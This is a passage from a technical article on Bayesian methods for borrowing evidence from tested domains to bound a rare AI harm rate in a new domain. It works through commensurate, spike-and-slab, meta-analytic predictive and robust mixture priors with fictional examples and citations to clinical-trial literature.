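If the evaluator fixes τ at 200, the new domain passes the 0.3% threshold even with three harms in 300 prompts. A domain with source C's rate would produce that many harms in less than 0.5% of runs. Fixing τ at a high value is therefore close to complete pooling and carries much the same danger.

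In the clean-run column, loosening the link from τ = 1 to τ = 0.1 hardly changes the bound, which peaks at about 0.33% near τ = 0.3 and then falls. At τ = 0.01 it is 0.14%, lower than at τ = 200. This low bound comes from the shape of the prior, as in the contrast-agent example, and the source tests contribute almost nothing to it. At τ = 0.01, the normal distribution is so wide on the log-odds scale that it puts about a quarter of its probability on harm rates below one in a million. A clean run isn't evidence against rates that low, so their share of the probability rises to almost half.

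Bennett and colleagues measured how much a commensurate prior borrows by finding the beta distribution that best matched the result and counting the cases it represented. In a similar calculation for the evaluator, source C is equivalent to roughly 9,500 new-domain prompts with about 10 harms when τ = 200. When τ = 1, it is equivalent to about 900 prompts with 1.3 harms, which is only just enough for a clean run to pass.

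### The spike-and-slab prior

The evaluator can use a spike-and-slab prior instead of choosing a single τ. This prior divides its probability between one large value of τ, the spike, and a range of small values, the slab. The spike represents the possibility that the two domains have practically the same rate, and the slab the possibility that they differ by an unknown amount. Agreement between the two domains' results moves probability towards the spike, and disagreement moves it towards the slab.

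Murray, Hobbs and Carlin (2015), in *Combining nonexchangeable functional or survival data sources in oncology*, recommend making the spike large enough that any remaining difference would be negligible in practice, and including values in the slab small enough that the source barely affects the new estimate. If the slab extends too high, the model will keep borrowing from a source that conflicts with the new data. In their experience, modest changes to the spike and the slab made little difference to the answer, but the probability given to the spike could matter a lot. They recommend choosing that probability by simulating a range of plausible true differences and checking how large the errors are.

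*hdbayes* (Alt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that fits this model. By default, the software puts 10% of the prior probability on a spike at τ = 200 and 90% on a slab that is nearly flat from 0 to 3 and then tails off.

These settings are easier to judge as ratios of harm rates. The difference in log-odds is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√τ, so it has a 95% chance of being within 1.96/√τ of zero. At τ = 200, that limit is 0.14, which keeps the two rates within about 15% of each other. At τ = 3, one rate can be about three times the other, and at τ = 1, about seven times. The defaults therefore give a 10% chance that the new domain's rate nearly matches the source's, and a 90% chance of a much looser link. The rates of the five fictional sources differ by up to a factor of 25, so even 10% may be too high for this evaluator.

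An evaluator can't copy settings from a trial without this translation. For example, *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019) concerns a measurement that varies among patients with a standard deviation of 0.4. It sets its spike and slab on the square root of τ, with the spike at 100 (τ = 10,000) and the slab from 0.01 to 1. The spike keeps two groups' average outcomes within about a twentieth of that standard deviation. On the log-odds scale, the same spike would keep two harm rates within about 2% of each other, and the lower end of the slab would produce the misleading bounds described above. Murray and colleagues suggest starting the slab near zero, but an evaluator who expects clean runs should start it higher. A lower limit of τ = 0.5, for instance, still allows a sixteenfold difference between the rates.

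### Why one pair of domains reveals little about τ

With only two domains, there is only one difference from which to estimate τ, the spread of the distribution that difference came from. This is like using one person's distance from the average height to estimate how much people's heights vary.

One pair of domains can provide strong evidence against a close link but only weak evidence for one. The other kind of prior that Hobbs tested, a gamma prior, shows why. A gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has two settings, a shape and a rate. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. If the evaluator knew that the true difference in log-odds was Δ, the update would add 1/2 to the shape and Δ²/2 to the rate. One of Hobbs's priors has shape 1 and rate 0.01, so its mean is τ = 100. If the evaluator knew that the two true harm rates were identical, the mean would rise only to 150. If they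 differed tenfold, it would drop to about 0.6.

In practice the evaluator knows neither rate exactly, which makes the evidence even weaker. Hobbs notes that when the results show no strong disagreement, the likelihood favors large values of τ but is almost flat over a vast range of them. He gives this flatness as the reason for using a spike.

In the fictional results, too, the probability of a clean run given source C varies little with τ. It is 74% at τ = 200 and 69% at τ = 1. With the default hdbayes prior, a clean run raises the probability of the spike from 10% to only 10.4%. The evaluator would certify the new domain, but mostly because of the prior chosen for τ, which the tests barely changed.

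Observing three harms is more informative. That result is about five times as probable at τ = 1 as at τ = 200, and it lowers the probability of the spike from 10% to about 3%. The evaluator would then refuse certification, as the observed rate of 1% suggests they should. But an evaluator who began with 50% on the spike would still have about 24% on it, even though the new domain's observed rate is ten times the source's.

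Hobbs also tried estimating τ directly from the results, an approach called empirical Bayes. The method squares the difference between the two observed log-odds, subtracts both sampling variances, and sets 1/τ to the result, kept within fixed limits. For 3 harms in 300, it gives a τ of about 0.2, a weight of 0.06 on source C and an estimated rate of 0.87%. Hobbs warns that the method tends to understate the uncertainty because it then treats this τ as if it were known. When the observed difference is smaller than sampling error would explain, the formula gives a value below the lower limit on 1/τ, so the method borrows as much as that limit allows, which in Hobbs's work corresponds to τ = 200.

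A prior that looks neutral may not be. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes one that Hobbs and colleagues placed on the logarithm of τ, a bell-shaped Cauchy distribution with a very wide scale of 30. It looks balanced because half of its probability lies below τ = 1, but only about 8% lies between 0.1 and 200, the whole range in the table above. Almost all of the rest lies at values of τ that make the two domains either practically identical or practically unrelated. Bennett and colleagues object more generally that choosing a prior on τ isn't intuitive, and that it isn't clear beforehand how much borrowing the prior will produce at different levels of agreement.

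They point out another effect of having only one source. When the model estimates both rates together, the new results also change the estimate for the source. This brings the two estimates closer, which raises τ and increases the borrowing. They compare this joint model with a version in which the old data inform the estimate for the new domain, but the new data don't change the estimate for the source. For the evaluator, the effect would usually be small because source C has 33 times as many prompts as the new domain. It would matter more with a source such as A, which has only two harms.

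### Borrowing from several sources

Source C was a convenient choice among the evaluator's five source domains. With source E and τ = 200, even a clean run would give an upper bound of about 0.6%, and the new domain would fail.

The hdbayes software handles several sources by assuming that they all share one true rate, from which the new domain may differ. Hobbs made the same assumption in his slides, while allowing for a fixed amount of variation among sources, and noted that it creates an asymmetry. The model questions whether the new domain is like the sources but takes for granted that the sources are like each other. (Alt and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet developed a commensurate prior for several earlier data sets. Hobbs's slides show one from 2012.)

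The assumption that all sources share one rate is plainly false for the five fictional sources. If it were true, each would have about 17 harms, and chance would not produce counts from 2 to 50. The assumption merges the five into a single source, and at τ = 200 the result is almost the same as complete pooling. The new domain's upper bound is 0.21% after a run with no harms and 0.22% after a run with three.

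A more flexible model gives each source its own τ. The basket-trial method does this with a separate spike-and-slab prior for each pair of patient groups. An evaluator could then borrow more from sources that resemble the new domain. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) describes a later version that sorts similar groups into clusters and borrows within each cluster. *Dynamic borrowing from historical controls via the synthetic prior with covariates* (2024) instead describes a method that borrows more from trials whose recorded characteristics resemble those of the new trial, to the extent that those characteristics predict the outcome. For AI tests, the characteristics might include whether the model used tools and how many steps each task took.

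Separate values of τ create two new problems. One is that after a run with no harms, the sources that fit best are those with the lowest harm rates. A domain with source A's rate would produce no harms in 300 prompts 94% of the time, compared with 22% for a domain with source E's rate. The model would therefore give more weight to the most reassuring sources, even though a domain with a higher harm rate could easily have produced the same result.

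The other problem is double counting. Suppose the evaluator sets τ to 1 for all five sources and combines them as if each were an independent estimate of the new domain's rate. The combined prior centers on 0.11% and allows the new rate to be about 2.6 times higher or lower. But source A's rate is about a fifth of source C's, and source E's is about five times source C's. Each source adds evidence, but if computer use is riskier than everything tested before, all five rates will be too low. Models that treat domains as exchangeable avoid double counting by estimating the spread among the sources, but they need enough sources to do so.

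### Tests in simulated trials

Hobbs tested the method on simulated trials of 180 patients, half of whom received a new treatment. One to three simulated earlier studies supplied 60 control patients each. The outcome was a continuous measurement with a standard deviation of 1, and the earlier controls differed from the new ones by 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The table gives the percentage change in the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect, compared with ignoring the earlier studies, so negative numbers are improvements.

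| Method | One study, difference 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Three studies, difference 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | −19 | +25 | +152 | −32 | +86 | +475 |
| Commensurate, gamma prior | −16 | 0 | +25 | −24 | +8 | +38 |
| Commensurate, spike and slab | −13 | +1 | +9 | −22 | +11 | +11 |
| Conventional meta-analysis (half-Cauchy prior) | −3 | −1 | +1 | −21 | +5 | +16 |

With one earlier study, the spike-and-slab prior kept about two thirds of the gain from complete pooling when the studies agreed, and avoided nearly all of the added error when they didn't. Conventional meta-analysis gained almost nothing. With three earlier studies, it did nearly as well as the commensurate prior, whose advantage is therefore mainly for evaluators with one or two sources. Every borrowing method had larger errors than ignoring the earlier data once the studies differed by 0.5.

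Hobbs and colleagues (2011) borrowed evidence between two colon cancer trials and found that this made the new regimen's reduction in tumor size statistically significant. The trials were unusually well matched. According to Hobbs's slides, the control patients received identical doses of the same drugs, the trials had the same main entry criteria, and the second began a year after the first ended.

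These conditions are easier than the evaluator's. Each of Hobbs's earlier studies was smaller than the new trial's control group, so it couldn't outweigh the new data as 10,000 source prompts can. The new trial also used continuous measurements, so it never had the equivalent of an evaluation with no harmful responses.

Wang, Poulin-Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating hybrid controls methodology in early-phase oncology trials*, tested the method with two sources and very few new patients. They based their simulation on MORPHEUS-UC, a trial of treatments for urinary tract cancers, and borrowed control patients from two earlier trials of the drug atezolizumab. The simulated treatment group had 16 or 40 patients, and the outcome was the time until the disease progressed or the patient died. They tried three priors on τ, each with one τ shared by both sources and with a separate τ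 for each source, and simulated each of four scenarios 500 times.

The choice of prior mattered far more than the number of τs. In one scenario with 16 treated patients, the earlier controls had three times the current controls' hazard, which is the risk of progression or death at any given moment. Complete pooling had a bias of 0.46 in the log of the estimated hazard ratio. A gamma prior with a mean τ of 1,000, which strongly favors borrowing, reduced the bias only to 0.38, while a gamma prior with shape and rate both 0.001 reduced it to 0.01. All three analyses used the same data, and none gave the two sources separate τs. Giving each source its own τ made little difference, even when the two earlier groups had three and twelve times the current hazard.

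The comparison with no borrowing is harder to trust. An analysis of only the randomized patients should be nearly unbiased, yet Wang and colleagues report a bias of about 0.3 for it in three of the four scenarios. That analysis doesn't use the earlier data, so something else must have caused the bias. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which prior to use than about whether to borrow.

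Even the best-performing prior could badly mislead an AI evaluator. A gamma distribution with shape and rate of 0.001 puts about 99% of its probability on values of τ below 0.01. In the simulated trials, where some patients did progress or die, this meant little borrowing unless the data supported it. But if an evaluator modeled the harm rate in log-odds and saw no harm in 300 prompts, the same prior would push the upper bound on that rate to practically zero, whatever the source tests had found.

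## Meta-analytic predictive priors: forecasting a new domain from several

If an evaluator has measured harm rates in five domains, the spread among those rates shows how far the rate in a sixth might lie from the rest. A meta-analytic predictive (MAP) prior uses that spread to forecast the harm rate in the new domain, and the evaluator then updates the forecast with the new test results. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and RBesT, a software package that implements it.

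### The hierarchical model

The forecast comes from a model with two layers. In the lower layer, domain j produces x harms in n prompts, with a harm rate p that depends on its true log-odds θ:

xⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), where log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = θⱼ.

The upper layer describes how the domains vary:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

Here μ is the log-odds of harm in a typical domain, and σ is the between-domain standard deviation of the true log-odds. (Most papers on MAP priors call this standard deviation τ, but commensurate priors use τ for a precision, so σ avoids confusion here.) The evaluator knows neither μ nor σ and gives each a prior.

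A σ of zero gives complete pooling and a very large σ gives almost no borrowing, as with the spread in Pocock's method. Pocock fixed the spread in advance, but this model estimates σ from the sources, so it borrows less when their results vary more.

A domain's rate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of e^(1.96σ) of the typical rate. That factor is 1.6 when σ is 0.25, 2.7 when it is 0.5, 7 when it is 1 and 50 when it is 2. In *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018) describe these four values of σ as moderate, substantial, large and very large variation between medical studies. They also recommend modeling the counts in the lower layer with an exact binomial distribution, which can handle a source with no recorded harms.

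### From the sources to a forecast

To build the MAP prior, the evaluator fits the model to the source domains alone. This gives a posterior distribution for μ and σ together, which software usually represents as thousands of plausible pairs. For each pair, the software draws one new log-odds, θ*, from Normal(μ, σ²) and converts it to a rate. The collection of draws is the MAP prior. In symbols, it is

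p(θ* | sources) = ∫∫ Normal(θ* | μ, σ²) p(μ, σ | sources) dμ dσ.

The forecast therefore accounts for uncertainty about the typical rate, the spread of rates across domains, and where the new domain falls within that spread. The last uncertainty would remain even if the evaluator knew the typical rate and the spread exactly.

Once the new tests are in, the evaluator multiplies the MAP prior by their binomial likelihood. Analyzing all six domains in one model would give the same posterior for the new domain. In the joint analysis, the posterior for θ* is proportional to

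p(new tests | θ*) × ∫∫ Normal(θ* | μ, σ²) p(sources | μ, σ) p(μ, σ) dμ dσ,

and the double integral is just the MAP prior before rescaling. The two calculations agree because, once θ* is known, the source results carry no further information about what the new tests will show.

The two-step version lets the evaluator publish the forecast before running any new tests. RBesT approximates the draws with a weighted mixture of beta distributions, each of which follows the simple beta-binomial update. Weber and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis of the spine. Eight earlier trials had recorded outcomes for about 500 placebo patients. The planners summarized these trials as a Beta(11, 32) prior, which carries as much information as data from 43 patients. This let them assign only six new patients to placebo and 24 to the drug.

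In Weber and colleagues' analysis of those eight trials, σ averages 0.38, with a 95% range from 0.04 to 0.87. Even eight trials with similar placebo groups leave the spread, σ, uncertain by a factor of about 20.

### The five fictional sources

The observed log-odds for sources A to E are −8.52, −7.60, −6.91, −6.21 and −5.29. Their average is −6.91, a harm rate of 0.10%, and their variance is 1.54. Some of that variance is sampling noise, which is about 0.5 for source A, 0.02 for source E, and 0.17 on average across the five. Subtracting this average leaves 1.37, and the square root of that, 1.17, is the estimate of σ.

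If μ is −6.91 and σ is 1.17, there is a 95% chance that a new domain's harm rate is between about 0.01% and 1%. The threshold of 0.3% has log-odds of −5.81, which is 0.94 standard deviations above μ. Before any tests in the new domain, the chance that its rate exceeds the threshold is therefore about 17%.

If none of 300 prompts produces harm, the chance that the new domain's harm rate is above the threshold falls to 5.6%. The evaluator wants this chance to be at most 5%, so the domain narrowly fails. The upper bound on the rate is 0.31%, compared with 0.99% without borrowing and 0.21% with complete pooling. If three of the 300 prompts produce harm, the chance rises to 79% and the upper bound is 1.3%.

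These figures treat μ and σ as known, but five domains are too few to estimate either precisely. A fuller calculation needs a prior for each. For σ, a common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero. Weber and colleagues use one with a scale of 1, which puts 95% of its probability below about 2.

With that prior for σ and a flat prior for μ, the five sources leave σ between about 0.6 and 2.1. (This calculation treats the sources' observed log-odds as normally distributed but uses the exact binomial likelihood for the new tests.) The 95% range for the new domain's rate widens to 0.007–1.7%, and the pre-test chance that the rate exceeds 0.3% rises from 17% to 21%. After a clean run, that chance is 6.3%, not much higher than the 5.6% for fixed values. Uncertainty about σ adds probability to both very high and very low rates, and a clean run then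 rules out most of the high ones. Certifying the new domain would take about 370 clean prompts, compared with 998 without borrowing.

After three harms, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 81% and the upper bound is 1.5%. A harm rate far from the sources' average also makes larger values of σ more plausible, which weakens the borrowing. This makes the MAP prior dynamic, though having only five sources limits how much the estimate of σ can change.

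### Choosing priors for the spread and the mean

The prior for σ can determine whether the new domain passes. The table shows the same calculation with three scales for the half-normal prior. The top row shows the result with both μ and σ fixed.

| Prior for σ | Average σ given the sources | Chance above 0.3% before testing | Chance after 0 of 300 | Upper bound after 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
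| Fixed at 1.17 | 1.17 | 17% | 5.6% | 0.31% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.16 | 21% | 6.3% | 0.33% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.87 | 16% | 6.0% | 0.32% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.32 | 6% | 3.7% | 0.28% |

Halving the scale from 1 to 0.5 makes little difference. Setting it to 0.1 amounts to assuming that domains are nearly alike, and the new domain then passes even though the source rates differ by a factor of 25. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use a scale of 0.1 in *HiBayES* for the spread of a model's success rates across domains, and call their priors mildly informative. They had thousands of answers in each domain, enough for the data to outweigh that choice in the estimates of each domain's rate. An evaluator with only a handful of harms doesn't have enough data for that, so if they copied the scale, whether the new domain passed would depend largely on the prior.

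Medical meta-analyses offer a starting point for σ, but it may be too low. Günhan and colleagues suggest a scale of 0.5 and support it with 37,773 meta-analyses, in which 95% of the estimated standard deviations were below 1.05. But those figures describe variation in treatment effects. Each trial compares the treatment with its own control group, which cancels many differences between trials, and nothing comparable cancels the differences between harm rates. AI results vary too widely to settle the choice of σ. The seven categories of the Chinese benchmark would put it near 0.1, whereas the six HarmBench categories would put it near 0.9 for the broadly trained model and 1.8 for the one trained only on harassment, before removing sampling noise.

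The prior for μ also needs to be chosen carefully when harms are rare. Luettgau and colleagues use a prior centered on log-odds of zero, a success rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1. This is reasonable for exam questions, but a harm rate of 0.1% is nearly seven standard deviations from that center. The secukinumab example uses a standard deviation of 2, which is still too narrow for the evaluator. If σ is 1.17, the wider prior still raises the estimated typical harm rate from 0.11% to 0.18%. The error is on the cautious side here, but it comes from a default setting, not from evidence about the model.

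### Why more prompts cannot replace more sources

Suppose the evaluator could afford to run a million prompts in each source domain. For J sources with about the same sampling variance s², and with σ known, the variance of the forecast for a new domain is roughly

σ² + (σ² + s²)/J.

More prompts reduce only s². For the five fictional sources, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.29 on the log-odds scale. Unlimited prompts in all five would lower it only to 1.28, because even if the evaluator knew the five rates exactly, they would still have only five examples of how domains differ.

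Fifteen more sources of the same size would lower the forecast's standard deviation to 1.20. They would also improve the estimate of σ, which matters more. Ignoring sampling noise, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from J domains is about 1/√(2(J − 1)), or 35% for five domains and 16% for 20. Even with unlimited sources, the forecast's standard deviation can't fall below σ, which is 1.17, and only tests of the new domain can reduce it further.

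Because of this limit, a forecast based on 50,000 source prompts is equivalent to fewer than 200 prompts from the new domain. This figure comes from holding μ and σ fixed and finding the beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the forecast.

Splitting the five sources into 50 smaller categories gets around the limit only if the categories differ from one another as much as separate domains do, and ten kinds of medical question probably resemble each other more than they resemble computer use. The model can account for this with an extra layer, in which categories vary around their domain's average and domains vary around the overall average, but the number of domains still limits what the evaluator can learn about a new one.

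### A forecast from one source

*Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2025) shows that a MAP prior can be derived from a single source but that, because one domain has no spread, the evaluator's beliefs about the spread then come entirely from the prior for σ. With a flat prior for μ, a single result is equally probable whatever σ is, so the posterior for σ is identical to its prior.

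With one source and a known σ, the forecast centers on the source's observed log-odds and has variance s² + 2σ². The variance σ² is doubled because the source and the new domain each depart from the typical rate by an unknown amount. A commensurate prior with precision 1/(2σ²) gives the same forecast, so a precision of 1 corresponds to a σ of 0.71.

Röver and Friede apply the method to a trial of the drug ramipril in children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. The randomized trial enrolled only 20 children, but observational data were available on 70 patients. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 made the observational data worth about 27 patients and narrowed the interval around the trial's estimate to about two thirds of its original width. The data can't determine which scale is right, and a scale of 0.25 would have made the same 70 patients worth 46, while a scale of 1 would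 have made them worth 13.

An evaluator who has only source C is in the same position. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 gives the forecast a variance of about 2.1, of which about 2 comes from the assumed spread.

### Exchangeability

The forecast treats the new domain's rate as one more draw from the distribution that produced the source domains' rates. This assumes the six domains are exchangeable, meaning that, before seeing data, the evaluator's beliefs about their rates would stay the same if someone shuffled the domains' names. Exchangeable domains may have very different rates, as long as the evaluator couldn't have guessed beforehand which would be high.

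An evaluator can often guess that a new capability will have a higher harm rate than the tested domains, since longer tasks and less safety training both point to a higher rate. The tested domains may also be unusually safe, because developers tend to test and repair the same domains at length. An evaluator who believes either of these things should expect a new domain to be worse than a random draw from the tested ones, and the 21% chance of exceeding the threshold is then too low.

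Domain-level predictors weaken the assumption. Let zⱼ be 1 if domain j involves using tools and 0 if it doesn't. The upper layer becomes

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ + βzⱼ, σ²),

where β is the difference in log-odds associated with tools. The evaluator now needs exchangeability only among domains with the same value of z, and σ measures only the variation that tools don't explain. RBesT accepts predictors of this kind.

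Suppose that sources D and E involve tools and A, B and C don't. The typical harm rate is then 0.32% with tools and 0.05% without, and the remaining σ falls to about 0.63. If the new domain is computer use, the chance that its harm rate exceeds 0.3% is about 53% before testing and still about 28% after a clean run. These figures treat the remaining σ as known. With the same source counts, accounting for tool use changes the result from a near pass to a clear failure.

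The same freedom could produce a false pass. If the tool-using domains had been A and B, the forecast for computer use would have been far below the threshold. The evaluator also can't fit many predictors with only five sources, because each predictor uses up information needed to estimate σ. The evaluator should therefore choose predictors before looking at the counts and have a reason for each. If that reason determines the size of the effect, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate β. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, the log-odds are higher by about log 50, or 3.9.

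In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) addresses a related problem among test questions by dividing them into finer groups of more similar questions. Finer groups need more tests to reach the same precision, and there may be no similar domains to group a new one with.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators already fit hierarchical models and sometimes propose reusing old results, though apparently not yet to forecast a rare harm rate in an untested domain.

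In the simplest example in HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau and colleagues pool 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimate success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Pooling mainly improves the overall score. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, because reasoning has over five times as many questions, whereas the hierarchical model places the overall estimate midway between the two domains. Pooling barely improves the estimate for each domain. The 95% interval for coding, 44% to 49%, is nearly the same as the interval from the coding answers alone.

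Luettgau and colleagues also analyze 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. The models tended to either pass a task every time or fail it every time, and a version of the statistical model that gave each task its own success probability fitted the results better. Evaluators of rare harms should expect harm rates to vary among prompts in the same way. All the examples in the paper concern success at tasks. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the results of each evaluation as priors for later ones, and using performance in some domains to predict performance in others, but they leave both to future work.

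The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends similar statistical models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, which measure accuracy rather than harm, and pooled results across questions and models. They distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions that could have been included. Like a MAP prior, an estimate of the second quantity is a forecast beyond the tests, but it applies to new questions of a familiar kind rather than a new domain. Modeling how difficulty varies among questions narrowed the intervals for this estimate. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that the added precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

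The nearest thing to a MAP forecast is from a biology trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of three tasks. An effect was hard to detect with so few successes, and after seeing the results the researchers fitted a hierarchical model that pooled all five tasks.

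Hong and colleagues used this model to predict that AI would multiply the success rate on an unseen task of the same kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling the five tested tasks gave an estimate for a typical task, which no single task could provide, but the range still includes no effect and a modest reduction. The study is relevant to dangerous capabilities, but it measures how often people succeed, which is not always rare. The success rate on the cell culture task was above 50% in both groups. The upper limit of 2.62 also depends on the assumption that an unseen task is exchangeable with the five tested ones, so a task on which AI help is unusually valuable could exceed it.

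Other work borrows across versions of a model rather than across domains. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated eight models answering 30 questions each, with average success rates from 30% to 75%. They then altered each model slightly, as an update might, and used the old versions' results as a prior for ranking the new ones. When there were few new trials, the old results made the ranking more accurate. When new trials were more plentiful, using the largest amounts of old data made the ranking less accurate than using new trials alone. Hariri and colleagues count every old answer as a full new one, however much the versions disagree, so their prior is fixed. They leave it to future research to develop guidelines for how much old data to use.

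*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to some of the questions. Its prior is that the new model will do about as well on each group of questions as earlier models did on average. The method did better than a random sample of questions, both for models within the earlier models' range of performance and for models outside it, where earlier research had found this hard to do. An evaluator whose new domain is riskier than every source domain is also working outside the range of earlier results, but has no benchmark that earlier models have already completed.

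A few studies deal more directly with harms or failures. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) analyzes 82,256 human ratings of how harmful eight models' responses were. Its statistical model accounts for differences among prompts and raters, so a harsh rater or an easy prompt doesn't distort the comparison of models. However, the ratings come from deliberately adversarial prompts, and the analysis compares models rather than forecasting a new category of harm. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, with failure defined by the evaluator. It uses the beta-binomial update as a baseline and describes that update as suited to a single domain with precise prior knowledge.

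Pilditch, also at the UK AI Security Institute, addresses rare events most directly. His software, optstop, uses a hierarchical model to decide when an evaluation has enough data, and in nine trial settings it would have cut the number of planned tests by 57% to 97%. It pools questions within a group but keeps groups separate. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop, because an estimate from a run with no successes can look precise only because rare successes haven't appeared yet. Pilditch also warns that intervals from such models can be too narrow near 0% or 100%. Even in a simulation with moderate differences among questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80%.

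## Robust mixtures: leaving room for the new domain to differ

A MAP forecast can be badly wrong if computer use is unlike anything tested before, and a few hundred tests may be too few to correct it. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, added a second, wider prior for cases where the sources are a poor guide. They applied it to a mid-stage trial, using control patients from four earlier studies, and judged that the design had desirable properties based on its error rates and estimates in various scenarios. Statisticians call the combination a robust MAP prior, or a robust mixture prior when the source-based part is not a MAP forecast. Holzhauer and Weber, in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, describe it as the de facto standard.

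### Two priors and a weight

The mixture is

prior(p) = w × S(p) + (1 − w) × A(p).

S is the source-based component, A is the wider alternative, and w is the probability the evaluator assigns to S before testing. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the components as two competing models, one for borrowing from the earlier data and one for ignoring them.

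The new results then change w. Let m_S be the probability that S gave to the observed number of harms, averaged over all the rates that S allows, and let m_A be the same quantity for A. Bayes' theorem gives

updated w = w × m_S / (w × m_S + (1 − w) × m_A).

Each component also gets its own beta-binomial update, and the posterior mixes the two updated components using the new weights. The weight w falls when the new results fit A better than S, which adds to the adjustment already built into a MAP prior. The mixture lets the evaluator center A on any rate, whereas both parts of the spike-and-slab prior center on the source's rate.

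### The update by hand

Suppose the fictional evaluator borrows from source C, which had 10 harms in 10,000 prompts, and counts each of its prompts as a tenth of a prompt from the new domain. S is then Beta(1, 999), with an average harm rate of 0.1%. The evaluator sets w to one half and has to choose A. The obvious choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). A more specific choice is Beta(1, 99), which has an average rate of 1% and puts 95% of its probability below 3%.

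For a Beta(1, b) component, the probability of no harms in n prompts is b/(b + n). With 300 prompts, that is 999/1,299 = 76.9% for S, 1/301 = 0.33% for the uniform alternative and 99/399 = 24.8% for Beta(1, 99). After a clean run, the updated weight on the source is therefore

- 0.769/(0.769 + 0.0033) = 99.6% with the uniform alternative
- 0.769/(0.769 + 0.248) = 76% with Beta(1, 99).

(The starting weights of one half cancel out.)

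The probability of x + 1 harms is the probability of x harms multiplied by (n − x)/(b + n − x − 1). For S, the probability of three harms is 76.9% × 300/1,298 × 299/1,297 × 298/1,296, or 0.94%. For the uniform prior every factor is 1, so three harms are as probable as none.

| Harms in 300 | Probability under S | Under Beta(1, 1) | Under Beta(1, 99) | Source weight with Beta(1, 1) | Source weight with Beta(1, 99) |
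|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.9% | 0.33% | 24.8% | 99.6% | 76% |
| 1 | 17.8% | 0.33% | 18.7% | 98% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.33% | 14.1% | 93% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.94% | 0.33% | 10.6% | 74% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.22% | 0.33% | 8.0% | 39% | 3% |

Three harms in 300 is ten times the rate the evaluator would expect from S. With the uniform alternative, the source still has 74% of the weight.

### Why a flat alternative protects so little

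A uniform prior on the harm rate gives every count from 0 to 300 the same probability, 1/301. Almost all of the probability therefore goes to results that nobody expects, such as 40 harms or 250. Three harms are unlikely under S but even less likely under the uniform prior. The formula compares only these two probabilities, so the source keeps its weight.

This is easy to overlook because the uniform prior is respectable in other uses. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found it to be one of only two common uninformative priors that agree with the rule of three. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, list it among the standard choices for the wide component for yes-or-no outcomes. Used alone, it gives a cautious bound, but inside a mixture it has the opposite effect. Winkler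 and colleagues warned generally that using uninformative priors to be conservative can backfire in later calculations, as it clearly does here.

The choice of alternative determines whether the new domain passes. After a clean run, the upper bound is 0.23% with the uniform alternative, which is below the 0.3% threshold, and 0.41% with Beta(1, 99), which is above it. The uniform alternative would let the evaluator certify the domain after only 76 clean prompts, but a domain with source E's harm rate of 0.5% would produce a clean run of that length 68% of the time. With Beta(1, 99), certification takes about 450 clean prompts, still less than half the 998 needed without borrowing.

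After three harms, the two upper bounds are nearly the same, at 1.8% and 1.9%, because even a 26% weight on the alternative is enough to raise the 95th percentile. The posteriors otherwise differ a lot. The average harm rate is 0.57% with the uniform alternative and 0.94% with Beta(1, 99), and the chance that the rate exceeds the threshold is 59% and 92%, respectively.

The problem remains when the MAP forecast from all five sources replaces Beta(1, 999). With μ and σ held fixed, that forecast alone left a 5.6% chance that the harm rate exceeds the threshold after a clean run. Mixing it half and half with a uniform alternative raises the chance only to 5.8%, whereas using Beta(1, 99) as the alternative raises it to 12%.

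### Lindley's paradox

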